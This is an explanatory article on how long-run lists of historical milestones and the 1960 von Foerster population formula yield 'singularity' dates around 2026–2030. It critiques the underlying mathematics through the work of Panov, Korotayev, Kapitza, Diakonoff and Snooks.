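# Singularity dates around 2030 derived from long-run sequences of historical events

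## How a list of past events yields a future date

Several researchers have listed turning points in the history of life and humanity, from the first cells to the computer, and found that the gaps between them shrink by a roughly constant factor. If the pattern holds, the gaps reach zero at a date that can be calculated, which for some lists is close to 2030. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, fitted a curve to 27 turning points that Theodore Modis compiled and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised, and obtained 2029. He obtained 2027 from a different list, by the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov. A formula for world population that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960 reaches infinity in November 2026.

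Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work, and Korotayev takes the closeness of their results as a sign of a real regularity in evolution on Earth. *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (Nazaretyan 2017) makes a similar claim for Australian, Russian and American calculations, but puts the turning point near the middle of the century. Most of this work belongs to Big History, the study of cosmic, biological and human history as one continuous process. The turning points go by many names, including "biospheric revolutions", "phase transitions" and "paradigm shifts". Here, *milestone* means any of these turning points, and *singularity date*, written t*, means the date at which the gaps between them vanish.

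How much weight the agreement among these dates deserves depends partly on the short calculation that turns a list of events into a date.

### Gaps that shrink to nothing

Take six invented events:

| Event | Number (n) | Year | Gap to next event (years) | Years left until 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 785 | 810 | 1,215 |
| B | 1 | 1595 | 270 | 405 |
| C | 2 | 1865 | 90 | 135 |
| D | 3 | 1955 | 30 | 45 |
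| E | 4 | 1985 | 10 | 15 |
| F | 5 | 1995 | | 5 |

The gaps form a geometric sequence, each a third as long as the one before. If the rule continues, the next event comes three years and four months after F, the one after that about thirteen months later, and the third about four and a half months after that. Let S be the sum of all the gaps after F. The first gap is 10/3 years, and the remaining gaps are a copy of the whole series at one third the size, so S = 10/3 + S/3, which gives S = 5 years. Infinitely many events therefore fall between 1995 and 2000, and none falls later.

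The events crowd together very late. One second before the end, only 23 have happened, and all the others occur in that last second.

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, wrote the general rule as

t_n = t* − T/α^n

Here n is the number of the milestone, counting from zero, and t_n is its date. T is the time from milestone 0 to the singularity date t*. The acceleration factor α is the length of each gap divided by the length of the next. It must be greater than 1, because equal gaps would never converge on a date. In the invented list, T is 1,215 years, α is 3 and t* is 2000. The date of event D is then 2000 − 1,215/27 = 1955.

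The same rule gives a quick visual test. Each milestone divides the time remaining before t* by α, and logarithms turn division into subtraction:

log(t* − t_n) = log T − n log α

So the logarithm of the remaining time drops by log α at every step. Plotted against n, it forms a straight line that starts at log T. Panov plotted his own milestones this way and obtained an α of 2.67 and a t* of 2004, give or take fifteen years.

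Drawing the plot requires a value for t*, so in practice the fit consists of trying different values until the points lie as nearly as possible on a line. If t* is set to 2010 for the invented list, the remaining times become 1,225, 415, 145, 55, 25 and 15 years. The first step divides the remaining time by 2.95, but the last divides it by only 1.67, so the line bends at its recent end. This happens because ten years is a large fraction of the time remaining after event F but a tiny fraction of the time remaining after event A. In a list that begins with the origin of life, the early milestones therefore help to fix the slope of the line but have almost no direct effect on the estimate of t*.

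### Why the curve comes out as a hyperbola

Korotayev works with a different quantity, the macrodevelopment rate: the number of milestones per year, calculated as one divided by the gap to the next milestone. If milestones are a century apart, the rate is 0.01 per year. For a list that obeys Panov's rule, the gap after milestone n is

t_(n+1) − t_n = T/α^n − T/α^(n+1) = (T/α^n) × (α − 1)/α

But T/α^n is just the time remaining, t* − t_n. Substituting that and turning the fraction upside down gives the rate at time t:

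rate = α / [(α − 1)(t* − t)]

The figures for event C fit the formula. With α = 3, the constant α/(α − 1) is 1.5. The time remaining is 135 years, and 1.5/135 is 1/90, the reciprocal of the 90-year gap in the table.

This is a hyperbola, a constant divided by the time left. Researchers usually fit a more general curve, C/(t* − t)^β, and estimate the exponent β from the data. If the spacing is exactly geometric, the derivation gives β = 1 for any values of α and T. Korotayev's fits gave exponents very close to 1 for both lists, and he found this more impressive than the two-year difference between the dates. It is less impressive than he thought, because any list with a steady acceleration factor produces the same exponent, so a β near 1 adds no finding beyond the steady spacing itself. The steady shrinking of the gaps still needs explaining, and its cause could lie in the history or in the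 way people choose milestones.

Tsirel (2020), in *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз*, reached the same result by dating each gap at its middle instead of its start. This changes the constant to (α + 1)/[2(α − 1)] but not the exponent. Korotayev, in an appendix, treats the milestone number n as if it rose smoothly with time, and gets 1/ln α. For the invented list, the constant is 1.5 with gaps dated at the start, 1 with gaps dated at the middle, and 0.91 with Korotayev's method. The constant in a published fit therefore depends partly on which convention the author used.

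Tsirel also points out that doubling or halving the number of milestones changes only this constant. Removing every second event in the table leaves A, C and E. The gaps become 1,080 and 120 years and α rises from 3 to 9, but the curve is still a hyperbola that ends in 2000. A long list and a short one can therefore give the same date, as long as both thin out evenly toward the past.

### The weight of the last gap

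A second consequence of the formula matters more for the dates around 2030. Let g be the gap between the last two milestones on a list. The gaps still to come are g/α, g/α², g/α³ and so on, and they add up to g/(α − 1). Hence

t* = date of the last milestone + g/(α − 1)

For the invented list this is 1995 + 10/2, or 2000 again. The singularity date lies one full gap after the last milestone when α is 2, and half a gap after it when α is 3. Panov cites earlier estimates of 2.5 to 3 for α, close to his own, so in practice the date falls less than the length of the last gap after the final milestone.

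Suppose that a list drawn up around 2000 ends with milestones in 1950 and 1995, so the last gap is 45 years. The singularity date is then mid-2017 if α = 3 and 2040 if α = 2. Everything before 1950, which may span four billion years of evolution, affects the result only through α. The result is also sensitive to the choice of final milestone. If α stays at 3, moving that milestone ten years later moves t* fifteen years later, because the last gap also lengthens.

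The formula is exact only when the milestones are perfectly spaced. Real lists scatter around the line, and a statistical fit uses many milestones at once, so a fitted date can differ from the one that the last two entries imply. The formula still shows why a list that ends in its author's lifetime, with a final gap of a few decades, was unlikely to produce a singularity date a few centuries or more away.

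### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

An exponential curve has no singularity date, so it is misleading here to call any fast growth "exponential", as popular accounts often do. The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 50.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
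| 75 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.54 |
| 90 | 3.48 | 10.00 | 2.83 |
| 99 | 3.94 | 100.00 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 4.00 | no finite value | 3.00 |
| 200 | 16.00 | | 3.86 |

The exponential quantity grows in proportion to its size, doubling every 50 years forever. It eventually exceeds any given number, but it is finite on every date.

The hyperbolic curve is 100/(100 − t), where t is the year. Its growth rate is proportional to the square of its size, so when it is twice as large, it grows four times as fast. Its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, and the one after that 12.5. These doubling times form a geometric sequence with α = 2 and add up to 100 years, so the curve goes to infinity at year 100.

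Logistic growth starts out much like exponential growth but has a ceiling, here set at 4. Growth speeds up until the quantity reaches half the ceiling, at the inflection point in year 50, and then slows down. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) gives the example of knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery leaves fewer to find.

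In year 25 the three values are within about ten per cent of one another, and the logistic one is the highest. Someone with rough data from the early decades could not tell which curve the data came from or whether that curve had an end date.

Growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. In a 2026 essay on the mathematics of self-improving AI, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows in proportion to its size times the logarithm of its size. Ord also shows that growth in separate steps can reach infinity by a finite date only if the time per step shrinks toward zero. Larger steps cannot make up for a fixed wait between them, but steps of equal size are enough if the waits shrink fast enough. In a list of milestones, each event, whether the origin of life or the printing press, adds one to the count, so the count accelerates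 only because the intervals between events get shorter.

Some of the confusion over names arises because Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, Nazaretyan calls it logarithmic and Korotayev calls it hyperbolic, though all three describe much the same pattern. In a list that obeys Panov's rule, the gaps between milestones shrink exponentially with the number of the milestone, the number of milestones so far depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, and the rate of milestones grows hyperbolically with time. Korotayev is right, however, that only the hyperbolic description, with the rate plotted against time, gives a date at which the curve goes to infinity.

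### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity of this kind is a point near which a function grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. The t* of a milestone list is a singularity, in this sense, of the curve fitted to the list.

Accounts of the technological singularity, a supposed event, usually start with a remark that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 from a conversation with John von Neumann, about progress "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that would surpass humans at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". Today the term commonly means the moment when machines outstrip human intelligence, a usage that owes most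 to Good's idea, but Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature. One is the inflection point of a logistic curve, where acceleration ends, which is nearly the opposite of an explosion. Only one, infinite progress in finite time, requires a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought it plausible.

Neither idea implies the other. Machines could overtake people while every measure of progress stayed finite, since even steady, linear improvement would get them there eventually. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a literal singularity in machine intelligence would need doubling times that fall to zero, and that there is no theoretical reason to expect this. A list of milestones can also have a singularity date without referring to machines, as the invented list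 above does with six events that have no content.

A date of 2027 or 2029 therefore does not establish what, if anything, will happen then. Panov, LePoire and colleagues argue in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity* that the pattern must change before t*, because the speed of evolution would formally have to become infinite at that date, which is unattainable. Kurzweil expects technology to accelerate enormously, whereas Korotayev, who calculated the 2029 date from the milestones Kurzweil used, expects a slowdown.

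## World population and the date of 13 November 2026

The most precise date in this literature comes from counts of people instead of milestones. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, reaching from the time of Christ to 1958, from encyclopedias, almanacs and international yearbooks. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They discarded estimates that seemed to copy one another, left 1958 out of the calculation, and fitted the general curve C/(t* − t)^β by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

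N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically missed the curve by about 7 per cent. The exponent had an error of only 0.009, so the curve is very nearly a simple hyperbola.

The year 2026.87 falls on 14 November 2026, but Friday the 13th also rounds to 2026.87, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke. He also pointed to the published margin of error of five and a half years either way, which gives a range from 2021 to 2032.

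The paper calls t*, the date at which N goes to infinity, "Doomsday". The curve had held through several technological revolutions, so the paper concludes that people always find ways to feed themselves, and that their great-great-grandchildren will be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. This assumes that the population keeps growing as it had for two thousand years. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", modelled on the thermostat, which would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to a little over two children.

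In 1960, TIME presented von Foerster as the latest man to warn of extinction. Rocha, who had discussed von Foerster's paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources curbed it, and thought that the future of systems that can regulate themselves cannot be extrapolated from their past.

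The paper also boasts that, with its formula and the evidence of their day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors shrink mainly because the date gets closer. Each is between an eighth and a quarter of the time then remaining, and the paper's own margin of ten years in 1960 is about a seventh.

The curve, extended backwards, reaches a population of one about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The paper gives that figure as a bit of fun, but it shows that a good fit over two millennia is little guarantee of accuracy outside that period.

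### Why growth might follow the square of the population

If the exponent is exactly 1, the curve is N = C/(t* − t), and its slope is

dN/dt = C/(t* − t)² = N²/C

The last step holds because N² is C²/(t* − t)². The percentage growth rate is N/C, so it rises with the population, and the doubling time is half the time remaining before t*. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time remaining, but its own formula gives 0.503.)

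Biologists usually assume that crowding increases competition among animals, so their population growth is logistic. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that this need not apply to creatures that communicate. People can form coalitions until humanity is in effect a single player against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at overcoming hazards. The growth rate per person would then rise with population.

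The economist Michael Kremer turned this loose idea into a model in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Its simplest version has two assumptions. The first is that every person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. If A is the level of technology and b a constant, then

dA/dt = bAN

so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When technology improves, people have more surviving children until income per head falls back to subsistence, so twice the technology supports twice the people. N is then proportional to A and grows at the same percentage rate:

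dN/dt = bN²

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with b equal to 1/C. More people produce more inventions, which support more people.

Kremer's most interesting evidence comes from populations that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age, and it does not depend on fitting a curve. If the model is right, larger regions should have advanced faster because they began with more people. By 1500 the Old World had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and mainland Australia, had died out. This order matches the prediction, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

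The close fit of the 1960 curve is weaker support, because other processes can also produce something near a hyperbola. Tsirel explored this possibility with invented population histories. The data alone also do not determine the date. The interactive page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers change the constants, and a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

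### The demographers' reply and the actual numbers

The article set off an exchange of letters in *Science*. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the demographer Ansley Coale wrote in 1961 that most of his colleagues had thought the paper was a joke and that the theory would not survive scrutiny. The authors replied that fertility and mortality alone might be enough for fruit flies but not for people, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist for help with the equations.

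The rude exchanges involved a substantive disagreement about how to project population. Demographers use the number of people at each age and assumptions about births and deaths. The hyperbola includes neither ages nor births, so it sets no limit on how fast people can reproduce. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026, which gives 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 5 per cent in 2007. Five per cent a year is about the highest birth rate that whole countries have recorded. In 2007 the formula would have required every country to match that record while nobody died, and in later years to exceed it.

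For a while, however, the physicists' 1960 formula predicted world population well. The table compares United Nations estimates with that formula and with a simpler version that later writers often use, N = 215,000 million/(2027 − t). All figures in the table are in billions.

| Year | 1960 formula | Simpler curve | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
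| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 96 | 107.5 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | 205 | 215 | 8.3 |

The original formula underestimated world population until the early 1990s. *Papers on World Population*, a list kept by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, includes his 1987 letter to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the article's publication and the date it predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy at about the same time. By 2000 its figure was 12 per cent too high, and the gap then widened very quickly.

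DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the population at around 8.3 billion a month before the date. The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. With t* moved to 2032, the late end of the range, and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

Most coverage on the day treated the date as a curiosity from a time with different worries. Reich (2026), in *Heute sollte die Welt untergehen*, checked the formula against UN data for the Swiss news site watson, under a headline about how humanity had escaped. Cohen explained to Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by recommending that people have fewer children.

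### How the feedback broke

The world instead went through what demographers call the demographic transition. Deaths fall first because of sanitation, medicine and better food. Births stay high for some decades, so the population grows very fast. Then births fall too, and growth slows towards zero or below. In 1960 much of the world was in the middle phase, which is why the population at first exceeded the curve's predictions, even though the curve was already rising towards infinity.

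The second assumption of Kremer's model failed. Technology kept improving, but people no longer had more children as their incomes rose. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 per cent. At 8.3 billion people, the simpler hyperbola implies an increase of about 320 million a year, but the actual increase is about 70 million.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as the cancellation of the singularity, because technological growth had depended on a growing population and population growth slowed. Machines only partly made up for the slowdown because they did not become researchers. Alexander suggests that AI might fill that role, by letting money buy research directly. That would be a different feedback loop with its own constants, and the population curve cannot be used to date it.

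Births have fallen further than almost anyone expected in 1960. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that humanity is probably below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that would keep the population constant in the long run. The population is still growing because so many people are of childbearing age. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, finds the recent decline concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and attributes it to modernity, which makes it easier to have no children and more expensive to have a third. The world has thus reached roughly the family size that the 1960 paper recommended, in most countries without the special taxes and laws it discussed.

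The population date still matters to the argument about milestones. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that the population curve has the same form as the ones he fitted to milestone lists, with nearly the same t*, and counts this as further evidence for a common regularity. The slowdown he expects would make t* an inflection point. Population growth reached its inflection point around 1990, when the yearly increase was largest, more than 35 years before t*. The percentage growth rate had peaked more than two decades before that. If the milestone curves behave in the same way, their t* dates are the latest by which the old pattern must have ended, and the change may already be decades old.

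### Kapitza's eleven periods

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza used population growth to explain why historical periods get shorter. Kapitza (1996), in *The phenomenological theory of world population growth*, started from the same square law but changed the equation so that it could not reach infinity:

dN/dt = C/[(t₁ − t)² + τ²]

Here C is 186 billion, t₁ is 2007, the year of fastest growth, and τ is 42 years, on the scale of a human life. A thousand years before t₁, τ² is negligible and the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. Near t₁, τ² keeps the denominator above zero, so the yearly increase peaks and then declines, and the population levels off at πC/τ, or about 14 billion. The equation gives 6.2 billion people for 2000, which is right, and 8.8 billion for 2026, which is half a billion too many. The UN now expects the population to peak in the 2080s at little more than 10 billion.

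The historical periods come from counting lives. Suppose that during one period the time remaining before t* falls from R to R/α. Adding up the population over every year of that period gives the number of person-years lived in it, and on a hyperbola the sum is

C ln α

R cancels out, so periods that shrink by a constant factor all contain the same number of person-years, whether they last a million years or a century. If α is 2.72, so that its logarithm is 1, each period contains 186 billion person-years, or roughly 9 billion lives of 20 years each. *Criticism of the justification of history acceleration with the help of synergetics* (Trubitsyn, 2023) gives Kapitza's own figure as 9 to 10 billion lives per period.

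Kapitza's human history begins about 4.4 million years ago. Getting from there to a last period of about 42 years in eleven steps requires an acceleration factor α of about 2.9, which is within the range of 2.5 to 3 that Panov cites. The equal number of lives in each period follows from hyperbolic population growth whenever the periods shrink by a constant factor, so it is not a separate discovery.

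Kapitza's list starts with the pebble tools of *Homo habilis*, followed by the settlement of Europe and Asia. *Homo sapiens*, speech and the use of fire come third. The settlement of America is fourth, pottery and bronze are fifth, and cities and the first civilisations are sixth. The Axial Age, when Greek, Indian and Chinese thought flourished, is seventh. The list ends with the Middle Ages, the modern era, the world wars and the present period of globalisation.

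Historical periods stop getting shorter once nearly 9 or 10 billion people are alive at the same time, because a single generation then accounts for all the lives in a period. Kapitza thought it absurd that periods could shrink further, to a few years or less. So he placed the singularity in our own time, as the point where the old law of growth stops applying and the population stabilises.

Trubitsyn, a philosopher at Novosibirsk State University, disputes the assumption behind the square law. Kapitza measured humanity's complexity by the square of its population because the number of possible links between people grows roughly at that rate, and he held that even in the distant past scattered populations interacted "slowly but surely". Trubitsyn replies that for most of that time humanity was a collection of almost isolated groups, and that a world system formed only after the European voyages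 of discovery. The model therefore appears to work for the ages before the worldwide interaction it assumes existed, but breaks down in the age of globalisation.

Splitting a population into ten equal groups with no contact cuts the number of possible links to about a tenth. If links drove growth, joining the groups should have made growth about ten times faster, yet a single value of C is supposed to cover all of history. Kapitza's best defence is probably that even very slow contact was enough. Over tens of thousands of years, a technique has time to cross a continent, and most people lived in the connected land mass of Africa and Eurasia. This defence does not cover the Americas, which were cut off for more than ten thousand years. Kremer's comparison of regions also supports Trubitsyn's objection, since it works only if the regions were separate. The feedback between people and inventions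 may well have operated within each region, but that is a weaker claim than a single law for humanity as a whole.

Kapitza also attributed the demographic transition to the internal dynamics of this single system rather than to a shortage of resources. Trubitsyn agrees that resources were not the cause, but asks why the transition then did not happen everywhere at once. It began early in countries that modernised early and has barely begun in some of the poorest agrarian ones, which suggests social causes such as city life, long schooling and state pensions.

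Last, Trubitsyn questions the evidence for the periods. Estimates of early population are largely calculated, so nobody can say with confidence that a given prehistoric period contained 9 billion lives rather than 6 or 12 billion. The boundaries between periods are also a matter of choice. Trubitsyn argues that a history of humanity should start with *Homo sapiens*, but Kapitza starts with *Homo habilis* and puts *Homo sapiens* third, which makes the record far longer. Because the boundaries are so flexible, Trubitsyn suspects that Kapitza fitted the stages of history to the population model.

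## Shrinking phases without a fitted date: Diakonoff and Snooks

Trubitsyn suspected Kapitza of fitting the stages of history to a population model. Igor Diakonoff, a Leningrad specialist in the languages and societies of the ancient Near East, had no model to fit them to. In *The Paths of History* (1994), he divided the human past into eight phases on historical grounds, and remarked only in the last pages that they get shorter. He calculated no acceleration factor and no singularity date. The Australian economic historian Graeme Snooks proposed an acceleration factor in *The Dynamic Society* (1996), but is not known for fitting a date either.

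Both names nevertheless appear in lists of calculations said to agree. Dobrolyubov (2019), in *Global Society as Singularity and Point*, cites the two books among works on an evolutionary singularity and says that different estimates all place it in the first half or middle of this century. Snooks is also the Australian in Nazaretyan's group of Australian, Russian and American calculations.

### From five stages to eight

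Soviet historians worked with five stages: primitive society, slavery, feudalism, capitalism and communism. Diakonoff kept the idea of a regular sequence but rejected most of the list. He argued that slaves did most of the productive work only briefly, chiefly in Rome under the late Republic and early Empire. The fief, land that a lord granted in return for military service, was a Western European arrangement, so calling every medieval society feudal described the world in European terms. In the richest modern countries most people work in services, so capitalists and factory workers are both minorities. He traced the idea of a perfectly harmonious communist future to Christian beliefs about the end of the world.

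Diakonoff's own phases are the Primitive, the Primitive Communal, Early Antiquity, Imperial Antiquity, the Middle Ages, a "Stable Absolutist Post-Medieval" phase, the Capitalist and the Post-Capitalist.

A change of phase requires both new weapons and new values, according to the book's *Introduction*. In its argument, weapons matter because they determine who can control whom. A warrior with bronze arms would have needed an overseer for every slave who held a bronze tool, so large-scale slavery was not possible until there were steel swords and armour. Later, armoured horsemen with castles could live off the peasants, until cannon ended their advantage. Ordinary tools mattered much less. Russian peasants in the nineteenth century still used much the same primitive plough as Sumerian farmers in the fourth millennium BC.

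Weapons alone are not enough to bring about change, however. People's values must also reverse, and strong-willed leaders are needed to start the change. The shift in values shows up in religion, art and vocabulary, usually over a long transition. Diakonoff thought that capitalism had arrived through revolution only in France.

Diakonoff dated the eighth phase from the first hydrogen bomb tests rather than the atomic bombs of 1945, because he thought statesmen and generals were still thinking about war in the old way in 1945. For the other phases he gave lengths. The start dates in the table are counted back from the first test in 1952, using 110 years for a phase that he put at "just over 100". The last column divides the length of each phase by the length of the next.

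| Phase | Approximate start | Length in years | Ratio to next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Primitive | 40,000 BC or earlier | at least 30,000 | 4.3 |
| II. Primitive Communal | 10,000 BC | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| III. Early Antiquity | 3000 BC | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| IV. Imperial Antiquity | 960 BC | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| V. Middle Ages | AD 540 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| VI. Absolutist Post-Medieval | 1540 | 300 | 2.7 |
| VII. Capitalist | 1840 | just over 100 | |
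| VIII. Post-Capitalist | 1952 | unknown | |

*The Complexity of Social Ties and the Diakov–Vinge Singularity* (Izmailov and Poizner, 2012) gives the same starting dates for the first three phases. Panov, who used the later phases in his own list, starts Imperial Antiquity in 750 BC, the Middle Ages in 500 and the capitalist phase in 1830.

### How regular the shrinking is

Each phase is shorter than the one before, but the ratio between successive lengths varies widely, and the largest ratio is more than three times the smallest. The length falls fifteenfold from Phase I to Phase III, only halves from III to V, and falls ninefold from V to VII. Phase lengths therefore change relatively little from about 3000 BC to the end of the Middle Ages. The geometric mean of the six ratios is 2.55, which is within the range of 2.5 to 3 that other authors report, but only one of the individual ratios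 is in that range.

Some of this unevenness depends on the dates chosen for the phase boundaries. Using Panov's date for Imperial Antiquity and leaving the others unchanged raises the ratio of 1.3 to 1.7 and lowers the next from 1.5 to 1.3. The first ratio is the least secure. Diakonoff counted Phase I from the emergence of *Homo sapiens* and wrote that it lasted "no less than" 30,000 years. Izmailov and Poizner date that emergence to 140,000 years ago, which would make the ratio about 18.

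Such a list easily passes the straight-line test that Panov uses, so a good fit is only weak evidence for any particular date. For the eight start dates in the table, a straight line accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time remaining, whether t* is 2020, 2064 or 2100. The time remaining falls from some 42,000 years to a century or so, a drop so large that even getting the length of a phase wrong by a factor of two hardly changes the fit.

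The shortcut formula adds g/(α − 1) to the date of the last milestone, where g is the 110 years of the capitalist phase. The resulting date varies widely with the choice of α. The average factor of 2.55 gives 2023, the ratio between Phases III and IV gives 2282, and the ratio between Phases I and II gives 1985, which had already passed when the book came out.

The singularity date also depends on when capitalism began. In Diakonoff's account, England had a political revolution in the seventeenth century and an industrial one in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth, but real power passed to the middle class only after the parliamentary reform of 1832, "and even then not at once". If Phase VII starts in 1832 and α stays at 2.55, the singularity date is about 2030. If it starts with the factories, say in 1780, the date is 2063. The theory gives no basis for choosing between them, since Diakonoff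 expected transitions to be gradual.

Diakonoff also wrote in the preface that he was no expert on the Middle Ages or the modern period, and that he had perhaps conceived the overview too hastily. His own research covered the first four phases, but he relied on other people's work for the last four, which almost entirely determine a singularity date.

### "Singularity of history"

Diakonoff is on the lists because of a phrase at the end of the book. Panov cites pages 352–353 of the Russian edition for the view that social evolution has accelerated exponentially since the Neolithic, and that this implies a "singularity of history" in the near future. The word "singularity" does not appear in the matching passage of the 1999 English edition, which Diakonoff largely translated himself. There he wrote of "symptoms of exponential acceleration" and of a graph on which the phases form a curve of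 "negative exponential development". "Exponential" is a reasonable word here, because he was describing how the length of a phase falls with its number.

Diakonoff thought it made no sense for historical phases to keep shortening, because changes would eventually come every year, then every month, week, day, hour and second. He thought some as yet unknown force would have to intervene. He hoped it would level the curve off, but worried that the curve might drop sharply instead.

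Diakonoff described two scenarios for the future, both based on population and resources. In one, humanity and most other life die out by the twenty-second century. In the other, the poorer countries enter the eighth phase quickly, their birth rates fall as those of the rich countries have, and the population stops growing. He considered a ninth phase very probable. The second scenario resembles the slowdown that Kapitza expected more than it resembles a singularity, and it is compatible with a ninth phase that lasts for centuries.

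Diakonoff's book gives no date for the singularity. It leaves the length of the eighth phase open, so he had no final gap to extrapolate from. Izmailov and Poizner nevertheless state that Diakonoff's singularity falls around 2064, citing a 1992 conference paper of his and a book that Panov published in 2008. The figure is probably Panov's, from a separate fit to human history alone.

### One sequence for the whole world

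Many historians would object to comparing the lengths of historical phases. Diakonoff observed that twentieth-century historians had tended to play down general laws, or had followed Arnold Toynbee, who treated civilisations as more or less separate, each with its own rise and decline. Diakonoff called this approach unproductive and thought it had recently gone out of favour. But if Toynbee was right, there is no single series of phases whose lengths can be compared.

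Diakonoff answered by pointing to Japan, which experienced neither the Crusades nor conquest by Turks or Mongols. He found the same phases there as in Europe, and he thought that South America also supported them. This is a serious argument, because if societies with little contact go through similar stages in the same order, the order probably has a cause.

The evidence in Diakonoff's book supports the order of the phases but not their timing, which a singularity date depends on. The book dates the start of the Middle Ages to the third to fifth centuries in Europe, the first century in China and the ninth in Japan. It keeps England in Early Antiquity until the Norman Conquest of 1066, then moves it straight into the Middle Ages with no imperial phase. If the English Middle Ages ended around 1540, they lasted less than 500 years, and the ratio of their length to that of the next phase is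 1.6 instead of 3.3. The Incas were still in Early Antiquity when the Spaniards arrived. According to Diakonoff, much of Africa, Asia and Latin America had not reached even the capitalist phase in the 1990s.

The phase lengths in the table therefore come from whichever region was ahead at the time, the Near East for the early phases and Western Europe and North America for the recent ones, rather than from any one society. Phases can get shorter in such a sequence merely because the lead passes to a region where a later phase happens to start early. One could defend the procedure by saying that evolution always consists of new things appearing for the first time, and milestone lists do generally use first appearances. But a record of first appearances is different from the law of development that Diakonoff believed every society obeys.

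Another complaint is that, in practice, the sign of a new phase keeps changing. Farming and herding separate the second phase from the first, an exploited class separates the third from the second, empires mark the fourth, and the fifth begins when ethical norms become dogma. A Russian reviewer concluded in 1996 that one could find three phases this way, or fifty. That is a little harsh, because the rule about weapons and values is meant to apply throughout. But the choice of boundaries does affect the arithmetic, since adding or removing one in the long level stretch would change the ratios.

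In *Igor M. Dyakonov's Phase Theory*, Kalimonov and Martynov (2006) think that Diakonoff's approach could serve as the basis for a global history, but they have reservations. They describe how the search for general laws turned much twentieth-century history into sociology, replacing people who have imagination and can choose with statistical forces. They also concede that his analysis of China and India is open to dispute and that he was not a specialist on either. Diakonoff himself pointed out in the 1970s and 1980s that nobody had yet classified those two societies by his scheme. They quote an earlier paper in which he admitted that it is not always easy to say where ancient society ends and early medieval society begins.

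Periods can still be useful. *Production Revolutions and Periodization of History* counts Diakonoff among the many scholars who stress their importance. It defends periods as an effective way to order and analyse data, and argues for applying mathematics to them. A historian can use eight phases to organise a book without supposing that their lengths follow a formula.

### Snooks's factor of three

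Snooks began with an economic argument and extended it to all of life. In his dynamic-strategy theory, organisms and human societies try to survive and prosper through four strategies: multiplying and spreading into new territory, conquest, commerce, and technological change, whose counterpart in other species is genetic change. A strategy eventually stops bringing gains, and those who depend on it must find another or decline.

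As Panov summarises the theory, the acceleration occurs because the outputs of one technological or genetic paradigm become the inputs of the next. Early bacteria, for example, released oxygen as waste, which poisoned many of the organisms then alive, but later forms of life came to depend on it. In human history, farming produced the surplus food that fed towns, and the crafts and trade of the towns supplied much of what industry later needed. Each new paradigm starts with more resources than the last, so it can run its course in less time.

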